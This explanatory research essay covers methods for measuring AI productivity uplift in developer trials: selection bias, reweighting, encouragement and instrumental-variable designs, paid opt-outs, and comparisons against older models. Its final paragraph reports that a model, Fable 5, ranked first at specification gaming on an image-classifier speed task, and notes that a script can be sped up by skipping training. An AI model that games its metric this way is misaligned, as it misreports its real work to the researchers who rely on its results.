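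### Reweighting to a target population

Researchers can also reweight participants by measured characteristics to match the population they care about. Suppose heavy AI users are 20% of a trial but 60% of all developers, and AI speeds up heavy users by 1.5× but has no effect on light users. The trial's average speedup is 1.08×. Weighting each heavy user by 3 and each light user by 0.5 raises the average to 1.28×.

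Estimating how much missing developers could change the result requires data about them. For open-source developers, some of this data is public, such as the size and age of their projects, but data on how much they use AI mostly isn't. Forecasts of how much time AI would save exist only for submitted tasks.

Reweighting also assumes that absent heavy users gain as much as those who joined. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, call this selection ignorability, and the trial's data can't test it. They show what happens if an unmeasured trait also affects how much people gain. When the trait has the same linear influence on everyone's gain, the remaining bias is:

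bias = how strongly the trait changes the effect × how much more common it is in the target population

How common the trait is gets compared after matching developers on the measured characteristics. For instance, running several agents at once might double a developer's speed factor, which adds 0.693 on the log scale. If the practice is 40 percentage points more common in the target population than among similar developers in the trial, the bias is 0.4 × 0.693, or 0.277. The true overall speed factor is then 1.7×, not 1.28×.

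Asiaee and colleagues suggest judging an unmeasured trait against one that researchers have measured. In TFD's estimates, the effect of AI differed by 0.077 on the log scale between tasks with large and small forecast savings. Suppose an unmeasured trait raised the effect by the same amount, and applied to all of the target population and nobody in the trial. The overall speed factor would rise only from 1.06× to 1.15×. To reach 2×, the trait's effect on the log scale would have to be about eight times as large. The 0.077 estimate is uncertain, so this is only a rough guide to how different the missing work would need to be.

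Reweighting can't correct for the absence of an entire type of developer, because it needs at least a few people of every type in the trial. Developers who refuse to write any code by hand will never join a trial that requires it.

### Keeping a register of all tasks

Much of this uncertainty exists because nobody recorded the tasks that developers withheld. Developers probably withheld tasks from METR's first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to define as a task, even though AI might have helped more with it.

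A trial could ask developers to register every task they plan to do before choosing which to submit. For each task they withhold, they would record a description, the forecast times with and without AI, and the reason for withholding it. They would then do the task with AI as usual and record how long it took.

Researchers would learn what share of participants' tasks and forecast hours was missing, and could reweight the submitted tasks to match the full list. Developers' reasons for withholding tasks would show whether they were avoiding long hours or tedium, which affects the direction of the bias. Each withheld task would still lack only one of its two completion times, with AI and without it. Researchers could compare forecasts of time without AI against actual times on the submitted no-AI tasks and correct for any general optimism, though developers might misjudge the withheld tasks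 in other ways.

Researchers could also pick some withheld tasks at random and offer developers extra pay to include them in the randomization. Survey statisticians call this double sampling. Suppose 40 of 100 registered tasks are withheld, researchers pick eight of them, and developers agree to randomize six. Those six represent three-quarters of the withheld tasks, so only 10% of all registered tasks remain unrepresented. If AI speeds up the six by 4× on average, and the unrepresented tasks by between 1× and 10×, the overall speed factor lies between 1.6× and 2.0×. Without the extra tasks, assuming 1× to 10× for all 40 withheld tasks gave a range of 1.02× to 2.6×. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, so a real trial would need many more.

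A register takes effort to keep, and developers may forget tasks or leave out vague ones. Researchers could check for missing tasks by comparing the register with a project's public issues and code changes. The register also contains no information about developers who never enrol.

### Randomizing pay for taking part

Researchers can learn about the missing developers by randomly varying how much they offer people to join. If higher pay attracts people who gain more from AI, the measured uplift will be larger in the better-paid group. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) randomized payments for answering a survey about work and linked the sample to official records, which also covered people who did not answer. People who answered had very different labour market outcomes from those who did not.

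The statistical method goes back to Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which treats selection as a variable missing from the regression. Under Heckman's model with normally distributed errors, researchers can calculate that variable from the share of people who take part. Applied to uplift, where p is the share of invited developers who join:

effect among those who join = effect for everyone + η × g(p)

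Here g(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ p. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, and φ is the height of the curve there. When everyone joins, g(p) is zero and there is no selection to correct. The number η measures how strongly willingness to join is related to uplift. Two randomly assigned pay rates give two equations, enough to solve for both η and the effect for everyone. Here is an invented example:

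| Offer | Share who join | g(p) | Speed factor among those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour | 30% | 1.16 | 1.1× |
| $150 an hour | 60% | 0.64 | 1.3× |
| Extrapolated to everyone | 100% | 0 | 1.6× |

Part of this result needs few assumptions. If everyone who would join for $50 would also join for $150, the higher rate attracts an extra 30% of developers. For the average to rise from 1.1× to 1.3×, these developers must have an uplift of about 1.5×, assuming each does as many tasks as those who would join for $50. The 2.2× uplift for the remaining 40%, who refuse even at $150, depends on the normal curve. If they instead resembled the developers attracted by the higher pay, the overall figure would be 1.4×. If AI sped them up by 10×, it would be 2.9×. Randomizing pay can therefore reveal selection and measure it among people who respond to money, but it can't show how much AI helps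 those who would refuse every rate offered.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works for surveys. In *Constructive Proposals for Dealing with Attrition*, DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006) applied it to a US trial that gave families vouchers to move out of poor neighbourhoods. The trial had in effect chosen 30% of participants at random for more intensive follow-up. The published version, *A Practical Proactive Proposal for Dealing with Attrition* (2021), reports estimates close to those from complete official records, with narrower confidence intervals than bounding methods gave. But about 90% of people had answered that survey, so there was little missing data to correct for. An AI trial that most developers refuse to join would require much more extrapolation.

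Behaghel and colleagues measure reluctance by the number of phone calls it took to reach each person, which avoids having to randomly choose some people to try less hard to reach. In a French trial of help for job seekers, only 57% of 798 people answered the survey. Among those who did, the programme appeared to raise the share leaving unemployment by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 9.6 points in official records for everyone. Comparing equally reluctant people in each group removed most of the difference. The method estimates an effect only for people who answer, but *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) extrapolates from late respondents to people who never respond.

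Behaghel and colleagues suggest that rising incentives could replace repeated calls. A trial could offer $50 an hour, raise the offer for those who refuse, and record the hourly rate each developer accepts. This works only if developers don't know the offer will rise, since otherwise they would wait for a higher one. The method also ranks everyone by a single kind of reluctance, although one developer may refuse because of the AI ban and another for lack of time. Dutz and colleagues allow people to differ in two unobserved ways, and their bounds were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods.

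The pay must affect who joins without affecting how long their tasks take. An hourly rate is risky because $150 an hour gives people more reason to work slowly or submit long tasks, so a fixed bonus for joining would be safer.

METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, but nobody can calculate η from that change because METR did not randomize it, and the tools and the mix of projects changed at the same time.

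Even a properly randomized version would have needed more developers. If METR had split its 47 new recruits evenly between two pay rates, the comparison would have had a margin of error of a factor of about 1.28 in either direction, larger than the gap between 1.1× and 1.3× in the example. Extrapolating to everyone magnifies the error, so the example's estimate of 1.6× would have had a confidence interval from about 1.0× to 2.5×.

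## Can incentives to use or forgo AI replace a ban?

Randomized pay can change both who joins a trial and who uses AI after joining, without forcing anyone to give it up. In an encouragement design, researchers randomize something that makes AI use more or less likely, such as a licence, a training session, a reminder or a payment. Each participant then decides whether to use AI. A developer in such a trial has little reason to withhold a task from the trial because it would take 20 hours without AI, since they can still use AI to do it.

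A trial that uses incentives instead of a ban measures the effect of AI only for people whose behaviour the incentives change. If nearly everyone already uses AI, incentives to use it change the behaviour of very few people.

### Who responds to encouragement

Suppose a company offers training in AI tools to a random half of its developers. AI use is 85% among developers without the offer and 95% among those with it. Every developer belongs to one of four groups:

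| Group | Without the offer | With the offer | Share in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | Uses AI | Uses AI | 85% |
| Compliers | Doesn't use AI | Uses AI | 10% |
| Never-users | Doesn't use AI | Doesn't use AI | 5% |
| Defiers | Uses AI | Doesn't use AI | Assumed to be none |

These groups are principal strata, like the kinds of unfinished task described earlier, but they are defined by AI use instead of task completion. The company can work out their shares if there are no defiers. Anyone who uses AI without the offer must then be an always-user (85%), and anyone who doesn't use it despite the offer must be a never-user (5%). The remaining 10% are compliers.

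### From the effect of training to the effect of AI

Now suppose that the average log time per task is 0.03 lower among developers who get the offer, so they take about 3% less time. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect of the offer. It's much smaller than the effect of AI on a person who starts using it, because 90% of the developers behave the same way with or without the offer.

Random assignment gives both halves of the company the same mix of groups, on average. If the offer affects work only by changing who uses AI, it has no effect on always-users or never-users. The whole difference must then come from the compliers:

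difference in log time = share of compliers × effect of AI on compliers

The share of compliers is the difference in AI use between the two halves, so dividing by it gives the effect of AI on compliers:

effect of AI on compliers = difference in log time ÷ difference in AI use = −0.03 ÷ 0.10 = −0.30

AI therefore cuts the compliers' time by 26%, a speed factor of 1.35×. Economists call this calculation the Wald ratio. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that it gives the average effect among compliers even if the effect varies between people, and they named this average the local average treatment effect. In the example, the compliers are a tenth of the developers, and the other nine-tenths could gain much more or nothing.

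The same division works for a ban that some people break, because such a ban acts as a very strong form of encouragement. In the Argentine trial by Cruces and colleagues, AI use differed by about 70 percentage points between the groups, so dividing the difference in results by 0.7 would estimate the effect for people who use AI when the researchers provide it and not otherwise.

### When the ratio goes wrong

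The result depends on the assumptions in the table below. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) lists the first four. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin also stated the assumption of no interference in a 1996 paper that developed the method further.

| Assumption | What it means | How an AI trial could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who gets the encouragement is unrelated to how they would perform | Managers send their most promising teams to the training first |
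| Exclusion | The encouragement affects work only by changing AI use | The training also makes existing AI users faster |
| First stage | The encouragement changes AI use | Everyone already uses AI, so a reminder has no effect |
| Monotonicity | There are no defiers | The training shows AI making mistakes, and some users give it up |
| No interference | One person's encouragement doesn't affect another's work | Trained developers pass tips on to untrained colleagues |

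Researchers can ensure independence by randomizing and check the first stage by measuring AI use. Randomizing doesn't guarantee exclusion, though, and Imbens and Angrist point out that neither exclusion nor monotonicity can be tested directly.

Exclusion is especially doubtful when most people already use AI. Jones considers a randomized subsidy for college tuition. Some students would attend anyway, but the subsidy leaves them with more money, which may change how much they work later. The ratio wrongly attributes that change to the students who attend only because of the subsidy. If never-users are unaffected, the error is:

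bias = (share of always-users ÷ share of compliers) × direct effect of the encouragement on always-users

In the training example, there are 8.5 always-users for every complier. If the training also lowers always-users' log time by 0.01, the ratio changes from −0.30 to −0.385, and the speed factor rises from 1.35× to 1.47×. If AI did not speed up compliers but the training made always-users 3.5% faster, the company would see the same 0.03 difference in log time, and the ratio would still give a speed factor of 1.35×.

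Defiers cause a different error because the ratio then measures a weighted difference between the effects on compliers and on defiers, which can be very misleading (de Chaisemartin, 2017). Suppose the training leads 15% of developers to start using AI and another 5% to stop. Use would still rise from 85% to 95%. If AI lowers log time by 0.30 for the compliers and by 0.90 for the defiers, the gains and losses cancel, and AI appears to have no effect even though it speeds up everyone who uses it.

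Defiers may be rare when the encouragement is a free licence, which gives people no obvious reason to stop using AI. They are more likely if the company compares two forms of encouragement. A workshop might attract more people overall than a cash bonus, while some developers would respond only to the bonus. Imbens and Angrist give a similar example of two officials who screen applicants for a programme. The official who accepts more people overall may still reject someone the other would have accepted.

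### How weak encouragement inflates the sample

Dividing by a small difference in AI use also magnifies chance errors. Dividing by 0.10 makes the margin of error ten times as wide, and narrowing it again by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many observations. More generally, under the standard assumptions, Imbens and Angrist's variance formula implies:

sample needed = sample for a fully obeyed trial ÷ (difference in AI use)²

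The next table applies this to several invented trials. The last column shows how many tasks each would need to match the precision of a 246-task trial in which participants followed every assignment, if the tasks varied as much in both. METR's first trial had 246 tasks.

| Trial | AI use in the two groups | Difference | Sample multiple | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully obeyed ban | 0% and 100% | 100 points | 1 | 246 |
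| Licences when few people use AI | 5% and 65% | 60 points | 2.8 | About 680 |
| Payment to forgo AI | 55% and 95% | 40 points | 6.25 | About 1,540 |
| Training when most people use AI | 85% and 95% | 10 points | 100 | 24,600 |
| Training when almost everyone does | 95% and 98% | 3 points | About 1,100 | About 273,000 |

Even the payment design would need almost twice as many tasks as METR's second trial, which had just over 800. The training designs would need too many for a study of that kind, though a large company that automatically records its employees' work might be able to run the smaller one.

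Dividing by a very small difference in use gives an unreliable estimate. If AI use is 95% in one group of 500 people and 98% in the other, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points, given the margin of error. An observed change in log time of −0.01 could then mean a speed factor anywhere from 1.2× to nearly 4×, before allowing for error in the log times.

Encouraging people to adopt AI becomes less useful as adoption approaches 100%. The remaining compliers are also unusual, because they haven't taken up a popular tool but would after a training session. Their uplift is a poor guide to the uplift of people who rely on AI most.

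### What the early field experiments measured

The method was much more practical at some companies because they encouraged employees to use AI when hardly any of them did. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments with GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access and let them decide whether to use it. The other developers had to wait, so these trials combined voluntary use in one group with a temporary restriction in the other.

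The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes a developer submits for colleagues to review. The percentages below are therefore changes in output, and positive numbers favour AI.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
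| Encouragement | Email, then two reminders | Email, training and support from managers | Invitations in random order over six weeks |
| Effect of offering access | +4% (−4% to +11%) | +9% (−10% to +28%) | Not reported |
| Effect on compliers, main estimate | +27% (+2% to +53%) | +18% (−19% to +55%) | +54% (−30% to +138%) |

Pooling the three experiments, Cui and colleagues estimate that adopting Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26% (95% confidence interval 6% to 46%). If developers spent the same total hours on pull requests, and the pull requests were the same size, each one would have taken 21% less time.

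Adoption in the Microsoft trial depended heavily on encouragement. Only 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, but two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. In the published appendix, Cui and colleagues estimate that over the first 29 weeks, offering access raised output by 3.9% overall and by 22% among compliers. These estimates imply that adoption differed by an average of only about 18 percentage points between developers with and without the offer. At that level of adoption, measuring the complier effect as precisely as in a trial with full compliance requires more than 30 times the sample. The confidence interval for the complier effect included zero.

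Microsoft also had trouble keeping its control group. It ended the experiment early because developers without Copilot had begun to ask for it. By January 2024, 64% of the former control group had adopted it, compared with 76% of the group invited first. Cui and colleagues kept the later weeks in their main analysis instead of choosing a cutoff, but gave more weight to weeks when adoption differed more between the groups.

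The type of encouragement may also affect who the compliers are. At Accenture, managers urged their teams to use Copilot, so some developers may have adopted it to please a manager. Microsoft only sent emails, so developers there may have been more likely to sign up because they expected to benefit. Cui and colleagues also note that an email might mainly reach junior developers who read all their email, or people who write little code and have less to gain.

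To test whether compliers gained more than other adopters, a separate analysis tracked developers before and after adoption, without relying on random assignment. It suggested that adopters gained 8% at Microsoft, below the complier estimate of 27%, and 53% at Accenture, above the complier estimate of 18%. The analysis assumes that adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the experimental estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that compliers always gain more, or always gain less, than other people.

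Only about 0.5% of Microsoft's control group had Copilot early on, so these trials had almost no always-users, an advantage that a similar trial would lack now. Imbens and Angrist show that when nobody uses the treatment without encouragement, the ratio gives the average effect for everyone who takes it up. There are also no always-users for the encouragement to affect directly. But the results apply to the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which mostly completed code as a developer typed, and not to agents that can carry out a whole task.

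### Email, meetings and the definition of a user

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a larger experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into software for email, meetings and documents. The six-month experiment covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms, early in companies' adoption of generative AI. The firms gave access to randomly selected workers, and the researchers used records of activity in the software to measure how workers spent their time.

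Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31% (a speed factor of 1.44×), for compliers who became regular users. The number of email conversations they replied to hardly changed, which suggests that they handled the same amount of email in less time. There was no clear change in the time spent in meetings or in Word.

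Here "regular users" means people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that access raised regular use by about 36 percentage points, but 80% of the workers with access used Copilot at some point in the second half of the trial. If occasional users also saved time, their savings are included in the 1.3 hours even though they count as non-users, which violates the exclusion assumption and makes the estimate for regular users too large.

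For example, suppose 44% of the workers with access were occasional users who each saved an hour a week. They would account for 0.44 of the 1.29 hours saved on average, and the saving for regular users would be about 2.4 hours rather than 3.6. When the researchers counted everyone who used the tool, they estimated a saving of two hours in the second half of the trial. Cui and colleagues defined adoption more loosely, counting any developer who had tried Copilot even once. Their estimates therefore include people who tried it and stopped, which could make the effect of continued use look smaller.

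Interference is another concern, because people write emails and documents together. The researchers compared workers who had more colleagues with Copilot to those who had fewer, and found no significant difference in Copilot's effects. But even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had access on average, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole team changes how it works. Some workers may also have used other AI tools, in which case the comparison was with work without Copilot, not work without AI.

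### Newer trials still restrict access

Two recently registered trials rely on an employer's control over its software rather than on workers voluntarily changing their AI use. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes an experiment at a large technology firm in 2024 and 2025. The firm gave a suite of AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff while others continued without it. All the employees who dealt with a given customer were in the same group, which limits interference. The planned outcomes include take-up of the tools, sales and customer satisfaction. The registration gives no results.

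*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered one-day trial with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India. The researchers assigned participants to no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one, and the firm removed everyone's existing AI access without warning. About 1,800 participants were not expected to attend, but their assigned condition couldn't have kept them away, because participants learned it only when they logged in.

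Some participants in the trial were still exempt from working without AI. More than a third had jobs in areas such as sales and marketing and typically couldn't code. The researchers thought that assigning them to work without AI would be unfair and demotivating, so they set these employees' no-AI scores to zero instead. Zero may be close to the truth for the trial's programming tasks, but the researchers assumed it rather than measured it. This trial has no published results either.

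An employer can impose such rules for a day, but METR's developers could leave the study. The alternative to a ban is to give them enough incentive to work without AI.

### Paying people to forgo AI

Suppose 95% of developers use AI without an offer, but only 55% do when offered payment to work without it. The 40% who change their behaviour are the compliers. If the offer raises average log time by 0.12, the ratio gives an AI effect of −0.12 ÷ 0.40 = −0.30. This is the same 1.35× speedup as in the training example, but it describes 40% of developers instead of 10%, and the trial needs about a sixteenth of the sample size.

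Paying developers to forgo AI also reduces one source of bias. Developers who never use AI would collect the payment without changing their AI use, and the money might affect their work. But there is one of them for every eight compliers, so even if the payment raised their log time by 0.10, the estimate would be off by only about 0.01. Developers who keep using AI receive nothing, so the offer is less likely to change how they work.

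The payment could still affect how compliers work, even if it is a fixed sum per task rather than an hourly rate. For a trial of tuition subsidies, Jones suggests giving some randomly chosen students the same amount with no conditions, to check for the effect of the money itself. Researchers could do the same with developers and see whether their completion times change.

A developer who accepts money to avoid AI for a week might save the tasks that suit AI best for the following week. To prevent this, researchers could wait until developers have registered their tasks, then randomize an offer for each one. If a developer declines, they do the task with AI, and it stays in the data.

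Someone might also accept the offer, work by hand for six hours and then change their mind. The researchers could let them forfeit the payment and finish with AI, and would then still have a completion time. But that time would include six hours of abandoned manual work, so the offer would have affected the completion time of a task that ended up using AI.

Even a successful payment trial does not measure uplift for the 55% who keep using AI. These people may gain the most from AI, as METR believes is true of those who avoided its trials. But researchers know how many of them there are and what work they do, which they would not know under a ban.

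### Extrapolating beyond the compliers

Researchers can learn more by offering several payment amounts. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect of AI among developers whose minimum payment for giving it up is a particular amount. James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed this approach, which connects the effect among compliers to the effect in the whole population.

Here is a version of the payment example with two amounts:

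| Offer per task | Share still using AI | Increase in log time from no offer | Effect of AI on people who give it up at this offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 | |
| $50 | 75% | 0.04 | −0.20 (1.22×) |
| $150 | 55% | 0.12 | −0.40 (1.49×) |

The higher offer persuades another 20% of developers to work without AI and raises log time by a further 0.08, so AI's effect on log time among them is −0.08 ÷ 0.20, or −0.40. In this example, people who demand more money to give up AI also gain more from it. If the trend continued in a straight line, the developers who refused $150 would have an average speed factor of 2.2×, and the average for all current AI users would be 1.8×.

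That last step relies on an assumption about people the trial never observed working without AI. If the effect instead levelled off at 1.49× for everyone who refused $150, the average for all AI users would be 1.4×. If AI sped those people up by 10×, the average would be 4.3×.

The ranking also requires that a developer who accepts $50 to work without AI would accept $150, which seems a safe assumption with cash. If people ask for more money mainly because they find manual work tedious, the estimated effects could stay flat or even fall as the price rises.

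### Asking people for their price

A selective trial directly measures where each person ranks in how much they value the treatment. Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg proposed the idea in *Selective Trials* (2012), which examines experiments where the results depend on participants' effort. People who value a treatment more may use it differently, and an ordinary randomized trial doesn't measure how much each person values it.

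For AI, the procedure could work as follows:

1. A developer states the smallest payment they would accept to do a registered task without AI.
2. A computer draws an offer at random, say between $0 and $200.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the developer's price, they receive the offered amount and work without AI. Otherwise they receive nothing and may use AI.

The developer has a reason to state their true price. Suppose it is $80. If they say $120 and the computer draws $100, they miss a payment they would have accepted. If they say $40 and the computer draws $60, they have to give up AI for less than it is worth to them. Economists have long used this procedure to measure what people will pay or accept, though participants need a clear explanation and some practice to understand it.

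Among developers who state the same price, only the random offer determines who works without AI. Researchers can therefore fairly compare completion times with and without AI at each price and see how AI's effect changes with the price. This would directly test METR's belief that the people most reluctant to give up AI are those it helps most, at least for prices within the range of offers.

The test would be weakest for the most reluctant people. With offers spread evenly from $0 to $200, someone who asks for $80 has a 60% chance of working without AI, but someone who asks for $180 has only a 10% chance. Anyone who asks for more than $200 always keeps AI. Drawing high offers more often would help but would be expensive. A developer who can finish a 20-hour task in two hours with AI, and who values their time at $100 an hour, would want about $1,800 to do it by hand. Each such observation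 costs more as the tools improve.

An experiment with Facebook shows that people will give up a service they use every day if they are paid enough. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and 61% named a price below $102. The researchers randomly assigned people in that group either to be paid for deactivating or to carry on as usual, so they could measure how leaving Facebook affected people's use of time, knowledge of the news and feelings.

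The other 39% wanted more money and were left out of the comparison, so the results describe only people who would leave Facebook for a moderate sum. An AI trial with a similar cutoff would exclude the developers who ask for the most money, but it would record how many there were and how much they asked for.

In the Facebook experiment, people also valued the service less after four weeks without it. Developers who spend a month without AI might get used to manual work and ask for less money to forgo AI, or fall behind on a project and ask for more. Enforcement would also be harder. The researchers could check whether a Facebook account was active from its public profile, but a developer can consult an AI model on a second device without leaving a trace in the code.

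## Can the comparison group use an older model?

Paying people to forgo AI gets more expensive as the tools improve, because people have more to give up. Researchers can also give participants less reason to avoid the comparison group by setting the tasks, so that participants have none of their own to withhold, or by letting the comparison group use an older AI model.

For the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two, submitting one would have added an expected nine hours of work. If the comparison group used an older model and the task took 3.6 hours with it, submitting the task would add an expected 48 minutes.

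### METR's pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud dated 30 November 2026, reports a pilot that made both changes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data.

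Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed factor of 1.8×. This early result comes from a single task. METR says its research notes are unpolished and get less review than its research posts.

The time limit reduces the problem of unfinished tasks, since everyone who stays to the end has a result to compare. Counting only active time excludes the minutes when an agent works alone, but this favours a slow model that needs little attention. In *Vibe Check*, a review of a later version of Fable, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recall the first Fable as powerful but slow. If participants in the pilot spent longer waiting for Fable 5, they gained less than 1.8× in elapsed time.

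The speed factor can also depend on which result the researchers use as the finish line. In this invented example, the script takes 100 minutes to run at the start:

| Script's running time | Active hours with older model | Active hours with newer model | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1× |
| 60 minutes | 3 | 2 | 1.5× |
| 40 minutes | 8 | 4.4 | 1.8× |
| 30 minutes | Not reached in 8 | 8 | More than 1× |

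After eight hours, the newer model's users have a script that runs in 25% less time than the other group's. This correctly describes the same data as the 1.8× figure, but it sounds much less impressive.

### Progress between models and uplift over no AI

The pilot measures how much better Fable 5 is than Opus 4.6 for people doing this task. Uplift over no AI has another component:

time without AI ÷ time with new model = (time without AI ÷ time with old model) × (time with old model ÷ time with new model)

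The pilot estimates only the last ratio. If Opus 4.6 made people 3× as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 5.4× as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84× their speed without AI, as early-2025 tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5× as fast.

A series of trials could supply the missing ratio. Suppose the first trial finds that people work 1.3× as fast with one model as with no AI, the second finds 1.4× for the next model compared with the first, and the third finds 1.8× for the newest model compared with the second. Multiplying these gives 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.8 ≈ 3.3× for the newest model compared with no AI. Only the first trial needs a no-AI group, and researchers can run it while people are still willing to work without AI.

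### When the multiplication works

The trials have to measure the same work. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define time uplift for a fixed list of tasks, as the total time the list takes without AI divided by the total time it takes with AI. If every trial uses the same list, the time with each intermediate model appears once on the top of a fraction and once on the bottom, and cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the list changes, as another invented example shows:

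| | Without AI | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| New feature | 20 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |

The first trial uses nine fixes and one feature, which take 56 hours without AI and 34 with the first model (1.65×). The second trial uses one of each, which take 18 hours with the first model and 6 with the second (3×). Multiplying the two speedups gives 4.9×, but the second model's true speedup over no AI is 2.5× on the first trial's tasks and 4× on the second's. The product is higher than both because each trial had a larger share of the work that its newer model sped up most than the other trial did.

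Researchers could easily make this mistake because they need tasks with clear goals and easily checked results, and AI companies have good reason to train their next models on that kind of work. Keeping the same task list for years doesn't solve the problem, because a task that is hard today may soon take an AI model a few minutes. It might be better for consecutive trials to share some tasks. If people using the same model are much faster on the shared tasks in the second trial than in the first, something other than the model has changed.

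The participants also have to be comparable across trials. No method of averaging can correct for a first trial that recruited students and a second that recruited professional researchers. Even with the same people in both trials, the choice of average matters. Suppose one developer triples their speed with the first model and gains nothing from the second, while another does the reverse. Both end up 3× as fast, but the average speed factor in each trial is 2×, and multiplying the two gives 4×. Averaging the logarithms of the speed factors instead gives about 1.7× in each trial and the correct 3× overall.

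Habits are harder to control. A developer who has spent months with a new model might give an older one a job that is too big for it, then lose an hour undoing the result. Suppose a task takes 5 hours with the new model. With the old model, it took 8 hours when people were used to working with it, but it takes 10 now that they are used to the new one. A trial run now would find a speed factor of 2×, when the speed factor would be only 1.6× if people still used the old model as well as they once did.

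The error goes the other way when participants are unfamiliar with the new model. Parrott and Shipper wrote that the first Fable "felt like a power tool only for the most AI-pilled of users". If they are right, the result of a trial like METR's could depend on how many heavy AI users took part. Having participants practice with their assigned model before the trial would reduce both errors.

Finally, researchers need access to both models, but companies retire old ones and governments can restrict new ones. Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the US government put Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release in June 2026, and users temporarily lost access. Multiplying results from successive trials makes access easier, since each trial needs only two neighbouring generations, but someone has to keep running new trials as new models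 come out. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 by September. In November, before the pilot came out, METR (2026) called the next model, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates has a margin of error of a factor of 1.3, and the errors are independent, the 3.3× could be anywhere from 2.1× to 5.2×. Biases in the same direction are worse, because three estimates that are each 10% too high make the product 33% too high. Avoidance can still affect the first trial. If developers kept the tasks where AI helps most out of it, and the true first ratio was 2× instead of 1.3×, the product should have been 5×.

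METR's pilot has no earlier results to multiply yet. METR's two developer trials included no-AI conditions, but they covered people's own open-source projects and a changing mix of tools, so their estimates can't be used for the effect of Opus 4.6 on a fine-tuning script.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes a way to test successive models that predict a patient's risk. These models affect patients only through what doctors do with the prediction, so if the old and new models make the same prediction for a patient, researchers can reuse that patient's outcome from an earlier trial and recruit fewer new patients. This would rarely work for coding agents, because two models almost never write identical code and what a developer does next depends on what the model wrote.

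### What set tasks leave out

If researchers set the tasks, participants can't withhold any, and people who have no suitable project of their own can take part. *AI and the future of work*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot that used common workplace tasks and aimed for a representative sample of the UK workforce. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), researchers gave every participant the same series of edits to make to a social media design, and a moderator oversaw the sessions. A moderator can also make it harder for participants to use AI secretly.

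The drawback is that set tasks are less like real work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes laboratory experiments as better at isolating causes and field experiments as better at capturing how people behave in their jobs.

A set task doesn't capture people's familiarity with their own projects. Someone who maintains a codebase might fix a bug in two hours with or without AI, because they know where to look. A newcomer might need eight hours without AI and three with it, since AI can search the code for them. The speed factor is 1× for the maintainer and 2.7× for the newcomer. Familiarity may partly explain why Copilot sped up programmers writing a small web server, while AI slowed METR's first group on projects they knew well. The two trials also differed in their tools and participants, so comparing them can't show how much familiarity mattered.

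Set tasks also tend to have a clear measure of success, which much research lacks. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5, which Willison describes as the same model as Fable 5 without the limits on security work. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In the pilot, the researchers had already chosen the measure of success, which was a shorter running time. Fable 5's advantage might be smaller in work where the hard part is deciding what to aim for.

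Another problem with a single score is that an AI model may improve it without doing what the researchers wanted, which is called specification gaming. In one test, three models each tried to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. The write-up, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, ranks Fable 5 first at both the task and the gaming. A fine-tuning script will also run faster if it skips some of the training, so researchers have to check that the trained model is still as good.

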